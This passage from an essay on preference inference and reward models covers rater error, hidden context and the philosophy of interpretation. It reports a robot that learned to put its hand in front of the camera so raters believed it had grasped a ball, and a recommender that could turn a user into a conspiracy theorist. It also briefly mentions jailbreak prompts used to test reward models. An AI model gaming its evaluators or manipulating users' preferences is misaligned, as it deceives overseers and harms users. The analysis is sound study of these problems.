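Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, to allow for slips that happen however obvious the right answer is. If a rater prefers one clip 90 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model alone gives that clip a lead in reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With the random answers included, the lead is ln 17 ≈ 2.8. The assumption changes the size of the lead but not which clip is ahead.

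Systematic mistakes can change the inferred order of preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker on a grid who can see only a few steps ahead. The grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom, and she heads for the bottom one because it is the only one she can see. A learner that assumes she sees both and only makes occasional mistakes will conclude that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of mistake reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the mistakes themselves did. A learner can still infer quite a lot from short-sighted behavior if it knows that the behavior is short-sighted.

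In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that even a nearly perfect account of a person's mistakes may not be accurate enough. When actions can vary continuously, a learner's model of a person can be almost exactly right in every situation, and the inferred reward can still be about as wrong as possible. The proof relies on a very contrived person, whose quirks affect precisely the actions that happen to be in the data and almost no others.

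Their second result excludes such people. It assumes, roughly, that when raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't turn her toward vanilla. Under a precise version of this assumption,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

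D measures how far the person's actual choices diverge from the model's predictions in the situations she reaches, and c depends on how strongly the assumption holds. A more accurate model of people then guarantees a smaller maximum error.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. For a person with false beliefs about what her actions do, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)², where Δ is the size of the error in her beliefs and γ is how much she values each step compared with the one before. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1,000 × Δ. An error of only 0.01 would allow D to be as large as 10, and at that size the predictions could be very inaccurate.

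The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They then tried to infer the pad's position from how the players flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of the pad's position kept improving. This is good evidence that small errors in such a model needn't be disastrous, but the researchers only had to infer a single number, which the game had fixed in advance. What someone wants from a conversation with a chatbot is much harder to describe, and there is no recorded answer to check an estimate against.

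### The hand in front of the camera

The clearest case of error involves a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that the robot instead moved its hand between the camera and the ball. The hand appeared to be holding the ball, so the people judging the clips approved.

A simplified calculation shows what went wrong. Suppose a rater values a grasp at 4 and anything else at 0. She judges each clip by how likely she thinks it is to show a grasp, and her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. From the camera's angle, she can't tell a hand around the ball from a hand in front of it, and she is 90 percent sure that each is a grasp.

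| What the robot does | Value to the rater | Her probability of a grasp | Score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Holds its hand in front of the ball | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Leaves its hand to one side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores fit her answers perfectly. She prefers the false grasp to the hand at one side 97 percent of the time, which is the rate a lead of 3.6 predicts. But the reward model has combined what she wants with what she believes, and it gives the false grasp the same score as the real one. If a false grasp is easier to produce, training will favor it.

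Giving the reward model the exact positions of the hand and the ball wouldn't help. The model could then distinguish the two cases, but it would still score them equally because the rater treats them equally. To score them correctly, it would have to represent what she could see and what she concluded from it.

On the best interpretation, the rater wants a grasp and falsely believes that she is looking at one. As with Nora at the mud-filled coffee machine, Lewis's principles of humanity favor attributing an understandable false belief over a strange desire, in this case a desire for hands that block the view. Her instructions, which mention grasping, also support this interpretation.

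The rater was judging the clips as evidence of what the robot had done, so her choice of the clip with the false grasp doesn't show that she wanted a false grasp. A defender of the reward model could reply that it captured her preferences between clips, which is all anyone asked her about. That is true in the sense that she chose that clip, but Sam also chose the wasabi, and his choice is not a reason to serve it to him again.

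OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. If the lines reduce the probability the rater assigns to the false grasp being real to 0.05, the value she places on it falls to 0.2, and she prefers it to the hand at one side only 55 percent of the time. A rater who wanted only the appearance of a grasp would have had no reason to change her answers, so the fix also supports the interpretation on which the reward model was wrong. The fix worked by correcting the rater's beliefs, and the reward model still could not represent beliefs.

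Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart* cites the robot hand to show how fragile human supervision can be. Steiner argues that inferring what people want requires choosing a model of them and their environment. He also contrasts a learner that only predicts when people will press "like" with one that explains why they press it. The first doesn't need to distinguish a good result from one that people mistake for good, because people press "like" for both. The second may predict individual presses slightly less well, but because it treats people as fallible agents with beliefs and desires, it can represent the possibility that someone pressed the button by mistake.

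This limitation applies to the usual kind of reward model, not to machine learning in general. The inverse planning model of the hungry student represented his beliefs and desires separately. Hong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learning a person's false beliefs about how things move made the inferred rewards more accurate. But someone has to build this separation into the model, and it is much harder to list the possible beliefs of a person reading a long chatbot answer than those of a student looking for a food truck.

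### Judgments without their context

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and don't include who made each one in the reward model's inputs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions she was following.

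They prove that, with enough comparisons of every pair, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it is why Mara's options came out in order of total wins. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the result is harmless because this ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise the two rankings can differ.

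Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developers ask students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of the students come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1, while the other 20 percent get a utility of 20 from it. The average utility is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But only 20 percent of students choose to see it, so the reward model gives including it a reward ln 4 ≈ 1.4 lower than leaving it out.

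The model would give the same score if the information were worth only 1 to the poorer students, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always correctly rank options by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

The model is clearly wrong about each poorer student, who wants the information and won't get it. It is less clearly wrong about the students as a group. Averaging their utilities requires a common scale, and a person's preferences among gambles don't determine the unit of her own scale. Showing that the group has a preference at all would also take a further argument.

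Hidden context can also distort what a model learns about one person's preferences. Suppose Mara is tired three days out of five. On those days she ranks comedies first, dramas second and documentaries last. On the other days she ranks dramas first, documentaries second and comedies last. Comedies beat each alternative 60 percent of the time. Dramas beat comedies only 40 percent of the time but always beat documentaries, so their average is 70 percent. A model without data on when she is tired will therefore rank dramas first, even though comedies beat each alternative most of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-style ranking.

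Comedies would have come first if nobody had asked Mara about documentaries. But her preference between comedies and dramas seems unlikely to depend on how often someone asks her about documentaries. An interpreter who knew about her tiredness would say that she prefers comedies when tired and dramas when rested, and could choose tonight's film without an overall ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found hidden context in a widely used dataset. In half of it, raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, and in the other half they chose the less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 4 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25 percent for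 a model trained on both. The combined model was trained on the same harmlessness judgments as the first, but it did worse because it had no information about which question each rater had been answering.

The researchers then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. One such model rated the harmful answer higher only 13 percent of the time and was almost as accurate at identifying helpful answers. The method does not recover the missing context, because the range of scores can show that the judgments conflict but not why.

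### How well do reward models predict new judgments?

Researchers can't check a reward model against the best interpretation of a person's behavior, so they usually check whether it predicts judgments that weren't in its training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people because many older tests reused prompts from well-known evaluations, and a good result on those tests may reflect earlier exposure to the prompts.

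Reward models have had mixed success at predicting people's preferences in recent tests. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on prompts from a chatbot arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Guessing would be right half the time. A public model was right for 57 percent of coding prompts and 71 percent of math prompts, and a proprietary one for 74 and 88 percent. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), several small reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalized answers, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the best model for judging robot behavior reached a correlation of 0.42 when it scored attempts one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs.

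None of these figures measures how often a reward model gets preferences wrong. People disagree, and even trained raters in the personalization study agreed only moderately, so a model that interpreted each rater perfectly would still fail to predict some votes if it didn't know who was voting. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models match human ratings less well when two answers are about equally good or when raters disagree. In those cases, a mismatch is the weakest evidence about anyone's preferences. A model can also predict judgments perfectly and still be wrong about preferences, as the robot hand shows.

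Other mismatches are harder to excuse. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models with users of a website who had ranked thousands of things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread, by choosing between pairs. On average, the models and users ordered about 65 percent of pairs the same way (a rank correlation of 0.29). The users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher. Developers train these models to score answers to prompts, so ranking bare words and phrases is an unusual task for them. Still, no sensible interpretation of the users would treat their ranking of the Holocaust as a mistake.

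### Preferences made up on the spot

Some supposed errors may not be errors, because the rater had no earlier preference for the reward model to get wrong. A rater who has never thought about bakery slogans may have no preference between two of them until someone asks her to choose. If her preference begins with her answer, the objection goes, a reward model that matches the answer can't have gotten that preference wrong.

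For many comparisons this seems right. To find out, we could show her the same slogans again next week in the opposite order. If she always picks the one on the left, no good interpretation will attribute to her a preference for either slogan. A reward model can still score one much higher than the other, and if everything about her indicates indifference, that misrepresents her. *Artificial Hivemind* found that reward models often assign quite different scores to answers that people consider equally good.

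The objection doesn't apply to the robot hand. The rater may not have cared about robots grasping balls until someone paid her to judge them, but she knew what to look for before she saw the clips. Many new preferences depend on older ones. Someone who compares two summaries of an unfamiliar article has no earlier preference between them, but she probably wants summaries to be accurate. If she learned that her favorite contained an invented quotation, she would take back her answer. A reward model that rewards invented quotations because she didn't notice one is wrong about a preference she already had.

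### The interpreter who knows everything

Interpretationists have to grant that a learner with Nora's whole record and the right standard, like Byrne's Ideal Interpreter, couldn't be wrong about what she prefers. But this offers little reassurance about real reward models, because the whole record has to include what she would have done in situations that never arose. Byrne gives an example in his criticism of interpretivism. You are walking alone in a forest and notice a rabbit in the grass. You show no sign of having seen it and forget it by the end of the walk. You did believe there was a rabbit, and if you had met a hunter a moment later and felt helpful, you would have told him about it. But a complete film of your walk might not reveal this, and Byrne argues that a record of what happened inside your head wouldn't be guaranteed to reveal it either.

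Byrne thinks this refutes the idea that an idealized ordinary observer could always discover what we believe, since ordinary observers can only infer such knowledge from our behavior. Lewis's version avoids this objection because the facts that determine Karl's attitudes already include what would happen if things were different. But nobody can give those facts to a reward model. The rater's answers, for example, don't show that she would have rejected the false grasp if she had seen it from the side.

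More answers of the same kind wouldn't bring a reward model much closer to the Ideal Interpreter. With infinitely many comparisons from the same camera, the false grasp would still score 3.6, and the Pell Grant would still rank too low. Developers would do better to collect different evidence, such as other camera angles, the raters' reasons, or their reactions when they learn what actually happened.

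An interpretationist who calls a reward model wrong means that a better interpretation of the same person ranks the options differently. This is enough for ordinary talk of error. For example, we say that a historian misunderstood a politician's motives when a different account makes much better sense of the letters and diaries, and we can say so without first settling what motives ultimately are.

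### Making the model come true

Interpreting someone can also change him. Byrne imagines someone who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him, but who would stop believing it if an interpreter came to find out. AI systems raise a more practical problem because they can change what people want. If a model predicts that someone will prefer a certain kind of video, and the system shows him such videos until he does, the model seems to have become correct.

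Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, discuss a man named Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure, which has a value of −100 to him, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at 100. Thirty exposures in a row would have a total value of −100 + 29 × 100 = 2,800, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations at each moment will therefore convert him, although he initially wanted it never to.

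Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Fixing the reward function at the start causes a different problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system will keep him that way. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

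An interpretationist should accept that Bob's new preference for conspiracy theories is real, since it makes the best sense of what he now does and says. A reward model that attributes this preference to him now is right, but one that attributed it to him before the first video was wrong about him then. His later behavior doesn't make the earlier attribution correct, because an interpreter who knows that the videos caused this behavior won't treat it as evidence of what he wanted before he saw them. A test on fresh judgments could easily miss the earlier error, since the model's predictions would improve as Bob changed.

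The rater who saw the robot hand still wanted a grasp after the robot had deceived her, so we can use her own preference to explain what went wrong. We can't do the same with the later Bob, because he is glad about what happened to him. His earlier self would complain about the influence, but that influence would be just as objectionable if the model described him accurately at every moment.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They find that each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is so cautious that a system following it would often do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. A reward model could correctly describe his preferences before and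 after the influence in both cases, but the developers would still have to decide whether the system should go ahead.

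## Do a person's choices and speech allow only one best interpretation?

If one interpretation of a person is better than all the others, we can call a reward model wrong when it ranks the options differently from that interpretation. But suppose two interpretations of Nora tie for best, and one puts reading first while the other puts scrolling first. A reward model that favors scrolling then matches one but not the other, and it is unclear whether the model is wrong.

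Some ties make no practical difference. On our earlier scale, a power cut had a utility of 0 for Nora, scrolling 0.4 and reading 1. Someone else could use 10, 18 and 30 instead. Both scales rank every gamble in the same order, so an assistant that plans her evenings can use either one. The choice of unit matters only if the assistant has to weigh her evening against another person's.

A tie between interpretations is harmful when each would justify a different action on the person's behalf. Suppose Nora's assistant can lock her phone at nine. The lock probably helps her if she prefers reading and keeps lapsing into scrolling, but it takes away what she wants if she prefers scrolling and only feels she ought to read.

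### Rabbits, cities and emeralds

Quine imagined a translator who notices that a speaker says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Quine argued that nothing in the speaker's behavior favors either translation. He also thought that whole sentences have rival translations. The ambiguity in "gavagai" is harmless for an assistant asked to bring one, because it can't deliver an undetached rabbit part without delivering the rabbit.

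The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example from Davidson. We could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, if we also take "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. If the interpreter shifts every other expression to match, the same sentences are true as before. Someone who asks for a ticket to Rome gets the same ticket under either interpretation. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. We can record the same temperature as 68°F or 20°C without concluding that temperature isn't real.

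Davidson also allowed a kind of indeterminacy that the comparison with temperature scales fits less well. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". We can interpret her as meaning green by "blue" and having a true belief about emeralds, or as meaning blue and having a false one. Davidson thought an interpreter could adopt either option and stick to it. Readings of 68 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius don't conflict, because they are the same temperature. But the woman's statement is true under the first interpretation and false under the second.

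Davidson can reply that her meanings and beliefs vary together, so each interpretation as a whole describes the same pattern of behavior. This defense is reasonable if we only want to describe her, but weaker if she asks an assistant to order a blue scarf. She has asked for a green scarf on the first interpretation and a blue one on the second. Showing her both scarves may not help, since she might pick the green one either because it is what she asked for or because she mistakes it for blue. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, note that critics have doubted whether Davidson's indeterminacy is as superficial as his comparison suggests, and the scarf example supports their doubt.

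### Lewis and Dennett on ties

Lewis expected fewer ties between interpretations than Davidson did. According to Elliott, Lewis conjectured in 1974 that if some interpretation satisfied all the principles perfectly, only one would. He offered no proof, and added that a counterexample would only show that we had missed a principle. This makes the conjecture hard to refute. Adding a principle is fair if people already use it when they interpret each other, but not if its only purpose is to break the tie.

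Lewis didn't expect any interpretation of a real person to be perfect. The correct interpretations are then the ones that strike the best compromise between the principles, and there will probably be several. An interpretation counts as admissible here if it ties for best or is so close to the best that the principles can't separate the two. On Lewis's rule, the truth about Karl is indeterminate wherever the tied interpretations differ. Nora might then have no determinate preference between reading and scrolling, but she would still determinately prefer both to a power cut, since every admissible interpretation ranks them above it.

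Lewis wasn't troubled by this kind of indeterminacy when the person's own state was unsettled, as with "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". He would have been troubled if perfect interpretations disagreed radically about an ordinary person's beliefs and desires, but he didn't think anyone had produced a convincing case of this.

Dennett was more willing to accept large differences between interpretations. In "Real Patterns", he argued that two interpreters could attribute very different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to establish which of them was right. They could find different patterns in the same behavior and disagree about which parts of it were noise.

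Suppose one interpreter thinks that Nora prefers reading but gives in to scrolling when she is tired, and another thinks that she prefers scrolling but reads when she feels guilty. Each correctly predicts what she does on 80 of 100 evenings, and they are never wrong on the same evening. Correcting either interpreter's errors takes about 72 bits, so if the two accounts are equally short, they tie by Dennett's standard.

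A third observer could do better by using both accounts. On the sixty evenings when they agree, she knows what Nora will do. On the other forty she can only guess, so she needs 40 bits of corrections instead of 72. But she has to state two accounts, and the second will almost certainly take more than the 32 bits it saves. Over several thousand evenings, it would save many times more bits than it takes to state. Even then, she would predict Nora better without having settled which activity Nora prefers. Her success would be a reason to look for something both interpreters had missed about the forty evenings.

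### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

Some interpretations remain tied even if a person is perfectly consistent and we know her entire preference ranking. Davidson used Jeffrey's decision theory, which represents preferences with a probability function and a desirability function. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that such a pair of functions exists if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a type of result called a representation theorem. But more than one pair can represent the same preferences.

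Suppose Nora is walking to the bookshop, which will be holding a sale, open as usual, or closed. The table gives two pairs of functions that could represent her preferences.

| What Nora finds | Probability, first pair | Desirability, first pair | Probability, second pair | Desirability, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sale | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A sale, or open as usual | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
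| Open as usual | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A sale, or closed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Open as usual, or closed | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Closed | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both pairs rank the six possibilities in the same order, with the same tie in the middle. But according to the first pair, Nora thinks the shop is more likely to be closed than to have a sale, and according to the second, she thinks a sale is more likely.

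The second pair comes from the first by the formulas

prob₂(s) = prob₁(s) × (1 + c × des₁(s))

des₂(s) = des₁(s) / (1 + c × des₁(s))

with c = 0.5. Any other value of c also works if it keeps 1 + c × des₁(s) positive for every sentence. The ranking stays the same because x / (1 + cx) increases with x. Multiplying the two formulas shows that each sentence's probability times its desirability also stays the same. For a sale, the product is 0.5 on both pairs. Her preferences can therefore tell us how much a possible sale contributes overall, but not how much of that comes from her expecting one and how much from her wanting one.

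Davidson hoped to recover probabilities with the formula prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not s)), but Nora's ranking doesn't fix the ratio between the two desirabilities. On the first pair, a sale has a desirability of 2 and its absence −0.67, so the formula gives a probability of one quarter. On the second, the desirabilities are 1 and −1, and the formula gives one half.

The ambiguity can reverse the order of two propositions' probabilities only if one proposition is sufficiently more desirable than the other, as a sale is more desirable to Nora than a closed shop. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate the ambiguity with two propositions about a woman called Karla. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same with Copenhagen in place of London. They argue that her preferences can't determine which she thinks more likely. But if she doesn't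 care where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number and their order can't change.

The ambiguity would disappear if Nora's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, because every value of c except 0 would then give some sentence a negative probability. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like this, and think it strange to make unlimited desires a condition for having beliefs. Unlimited utilities also lead to well-known paradoxes about gambles with infinite expected value.

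If an assistant only has to predict which of the six possibilities Nora would rather hear about, it can use either pair. But suppose it knows, and she doesn't, that the usual shop will be open as usual, while a second shop is equally likely to have a sale or be closed. With the first set of desirabilities, the second shop is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, which is better than the usual shop's 0, so the assistant should send her to the second shop. With the other set, the second shop is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the assistant should send her to the usual one. The two interpretations agree about her whole ranking, but choosing between them arbitrarily can now harm her, because they give opposite advice once the assistant replaces her beliefs with better ones and keeps her desires.

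The interpreter can try to break this tie by telling Nora that the chance of a sale is one half. Suppose she then chooses the second shop. With the first set of desirabilities, this makes sense if she accepts those odds. With the second set, she would have to believe that the chance is more than two-thirds, which would be wishful thinking. Under Lewis's principles of humanity, the interpreter should prefer the first pair, unless there are other signs that Nora is an optimist about sales. Asking her what she thinks the chance is would also help. But many people do believe what they would like to be true, so an interpreter may often find it hard to tell whether someone wants a sale very much and judges the odds realistically, or wants it less and overestimates them.

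Lyle Zynda's "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000) shows that the same preferences can also be represented without probabilities or expected utility. Suppose we multiply someone's probability for each proposition by 9 and add 1, so that her degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. These numbers aren't probabilities, because her degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation always add up to 11. Suppose also that she values a gamble by subtracting 1 from her degree of belief in each outcome, multiplying by the outcome's utility, and adding up the results. She will make the same choices as someone who maximizes expected utility. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that consistent preferences alone prove that people have probabilities in their heads. It makes no difference to an assistant, which can convert between the two descriptions without losing anything,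 as with temperature scales.

### The last apple

An interpreter also has to decide what the options were. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. If his options are just "this apple" and "nothing", his choices look inconsistent, since a second apple shouldn't make the first one better than nothing.

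He chooses this way because he doesn't want to be the person who takes the last apple. If the interpreter describes the options as "taking the last apple", "taking an apple and leaving one" and "taking nothing", his choices are consistent. This description seems right because it captures what he cares about.

The same method can make any behavior consistent. The best ranking of Mara's three activities contradicted 11 of her 30 choices. If we treat "scrolling when she could have walked" and "scrolling when she could have read" as different options, and split walking and reading the same way, the best ranking contradicts only 9. If we also include the date in each option, no option comes up twice, so the best ranking contradicts none of her choices but can't predict what she will do tomorrow.

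In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so they count as different outcomes for the guest. A difference in date alone usually wouldn't be enough. Under Broome's rule, an interpreter must judge what it is reasonable to care about before deciding whether someone is consistent. Lewis's principles of humanity require similar judgments.

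How a host describes a guest's choices can affect what she should do. If the guest wants an apple but also wants to be polite, she should bring more from the kitchen. If his choices are just erratic, there is less point in bringing more. More evidence would help in this case, since a polite guest will probably take the last apple when he is alone and nobody else could want it.

### Karl in his bubble

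In "New Work for a Theory of Universals", Lewis gave a general argument that fit alone can't settle what someone believes and wants. He grouped together all the possible worlds in which Karl receives the same evidence and behaves the same way. An interpretation's fit depends on the total probability it gives each group and the average utility within the group, not on how they are distributed among the group's worlds.

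Suppose an interpretation gives an ordinary world a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 10. It gives probability 0 and utility 0 to another world in the same group, where everything Karl never observes is bizarre. If we swap the two worlds' numbers, the group's total probability is still 0.2, and its contribution to expected utility is still 0.2 × 10 = 2. The new interpretation fits Karl's behavior exactly as well, but now the bizarre world has a probability of 0.2. If we make similar swaps for all the ordinary worlds he considers likely, we get an interpretation in which he is confident that the parts of the world he never observes are bizarre.

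Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops this argument into what he calls the bubble puzzle. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end so that they fly up and he can catch them. The sensible interpretation is that he wants to be rich in an ordinary world and believes that he lives in one. On the rival interpretation, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. He gives almost no probability to ordinary worlds, and doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in them. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw. If the bubble is large enough to contain everything he perceives and does, an interpreter can explain the rest of his behavior in the same way.

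The puzzle depends on how we assume rational people choose. Williams says that Lewis's original argument works under one theory of practical rationality but fails under causal decision theory, which Lewis himself endorsed. On that theory, people evaluate an action by what it would cause rather than by what it would be evidence for. Williams also suggests ways to generalize the argument to survive such objections, so switching theories may not fully solve the puzzle.

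An assistant would act very differently on the two interpretations. It knows that the world outside Karl's neighborhood is ordinary. If he doesn't care what happens to him in ordinary worlds, it has no reason to help him catch the banknotes or do anything else for him. As with Nora and the bookshop, the two interpretations lead to the same actions only when each set of desires is paired with its own set of beliefs.

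It is still hard to take the bubble interpretation seriously. Nothing in Karl's life gives him reason to think that the laws of nature change a few hundred miles away, and it would make no sense for him to want money only if they do. The principles of humanity exclude this interpretation, just as they excluded the mud in the coffee machine. Lewis also thought that some contents are too gerrymandered to be natural objects of belief or desire. One of his examples was a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. This reasoning seems sound, and the bubble puzzle shows that interpretationists need it.

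### Three ways to miss

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use representation theorems to argue against interpretationism more generally. They say that if the physical facts settle what Karla believes and desires, an ideal interpreter should be able to work it out from those facts. The most promising method is to infer her preferences from her behavior, then use a representation theorem to derive her beliefs and desires from those preferences. They argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways.

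Jeffrey's theory makes fairly modest demands on Karla's preferences, but it leaves her beliefs underdetermined, as the bookshop example shows. For Davidson, the problem also affects language, because his interpreter works out what a speaker means from the sentences the speaker holds true. Suppose that holding a sentence true requires giving it a probability of at least 0.6. Nora gives "The shop will be open" a probability of 0.5 on the first pair in the table, so she doesn't hold it true, but she gives it 0.75 on the second, so she does. The interpreter would start from a different list of sentences in each case and might translate her sentences differently.

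Leonard Savage's 1954 theory avoids this ambiguity and yields a single probability function, but only by requiring preferences that no real person has. It assumes that for every possible consequence, there is an act that produces it whatever happens. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, she must have a preference about an act whose consequences are the same whether that happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that two such acts are enough, but even two seem impossible. If having beliefs consists in satisfying the theory, it would follow that nobody has beliefs.

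Other theorists add information that behavior doesn't provide. James Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by how confident Karla is in them. Together with her preferences, this ranking determines her probabilities, but the interpreter was supposed to discover how confident she is. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she would rather have true. Davidson's interpreter could ask her to compare the sentences, but only after identifying her word for "if". Davidson's method for finding logical words can't identify Bradley's "if", because it works only for words like "not both", where the truth of the parts determines the truth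 of the whole.

Elliott replies that this argument doesn't apply to Lewis, who never tried to derive beliefs and desires from preferences alone. He also distinguishes what a decision theory requires from what a theorem about it requires. Jeffrey's theorem, for example, requires preferences over infinitely many propositions, but his theory can describe someone who has considered only six. The theory requires only that Karl's preferences be compatible with some coherent set of beliefs and desires. Elliott thinks the theorems show that preferences don't generally determine beliefs and desires, which is the opposite of what people often conclude from them, because the theorems give a unique result only under unrealistic conditions.

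Lewis's interpreter can also use the person's evidence and the principles of humanity. If Nora has found a sale on one visit in four, that supports the first pair of functions in the table. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this reply and object that the interpreter can't apply such principles without already knowing how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she received it. Elliott answers that the interpreter doesn't have to settle these things first. The interpreter can solve for experiences, beliefs and desires together, using what typically causes each state and what each state typically causes.

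Elliott's defense of Lewis seems right, since an interpreter who worked only from preferences would ignore most of what we know about people. But the defense doesn't prove that the remaining evidence allows only one interpretation. Lewis sketched the principles of humanity too loosely for anyone to show that they have a unique solution. The trilemma is a more serious problem for Davidson, because his unified theory does use Jeffrey's framework to extract probabilities before it translates anything.

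How much this matters depends partly on what one expects interpretation to settle. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that Karla often has definite attitudes, so for them an account that leaves those attitudes open has failed. Someone who accepts Lewis's rule for ties can say that her attitudes aren't definite where all the evidence and principles fail to settle them. This is plausible for small differences in how likely she thinks snow is, but it would be much less plausible if the evidence couldn't even settle whether she expects the shop to be open.

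### What an assistant changes

An assistant that only does what Nora would do in its place rarely has to choose between interpretations that predict the same choices. But most people also want an assistant to use information they lack or help them avoid mistakes. To do this for Nora, it has to take the desires that an interpretation attributes to her and combine them with different beliefs and habits. Interpretations that all match everything she did can then imply different actions for the assistant to take on her behalf.

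As a rough test, a tie is harmful if it makes a difference once the assistant replaces the person's beliefs with true ones. Changing the zero and unit of Nora's utilities, using Zynda's numbers or shifting the reference of "Rome" makes no difference even then. The two pairs for the bookshop and the two accounts of Karl do make a difference, so an assistant would have to rely on the person's evidence and on judgments about what is reasonable. These easily rule out Karl's bubble and often help with the bookshop.

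They help much less with Nora's phone. Both interpretations of her evenings give her the same ordinary beliefs, and each gives her a desire that is reasonable for someone with her life. They differ on whether the twenty-one evenings when she scrolled were lapses. Telling her everything the assistant knows about phones and novels might not settle this, because lack of information may not be why she scrolls. Asking her is sensible, but an interpreter who thinks she prefers scrolling will treat "I'd rather read" as what she thinks she ought to say. The assistant could suggest a week with the lock and see whether she keeps it on afterwards, but if she turns it off, one interpreter can call that a decision and the other a relapse.

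## Can simplicity separate what a person wants from their mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't separate what a person wants from their mistakes. Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, and Dennett's standard already favors short descriptions. But some of the shortest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd, and any sensible explanation has a rival of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite of everything. By this argument, choosing the simpler account of Nora's evenings can't tell us whether turning off the phone lock was a decision or a relapse.

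### Splitting a policy in two

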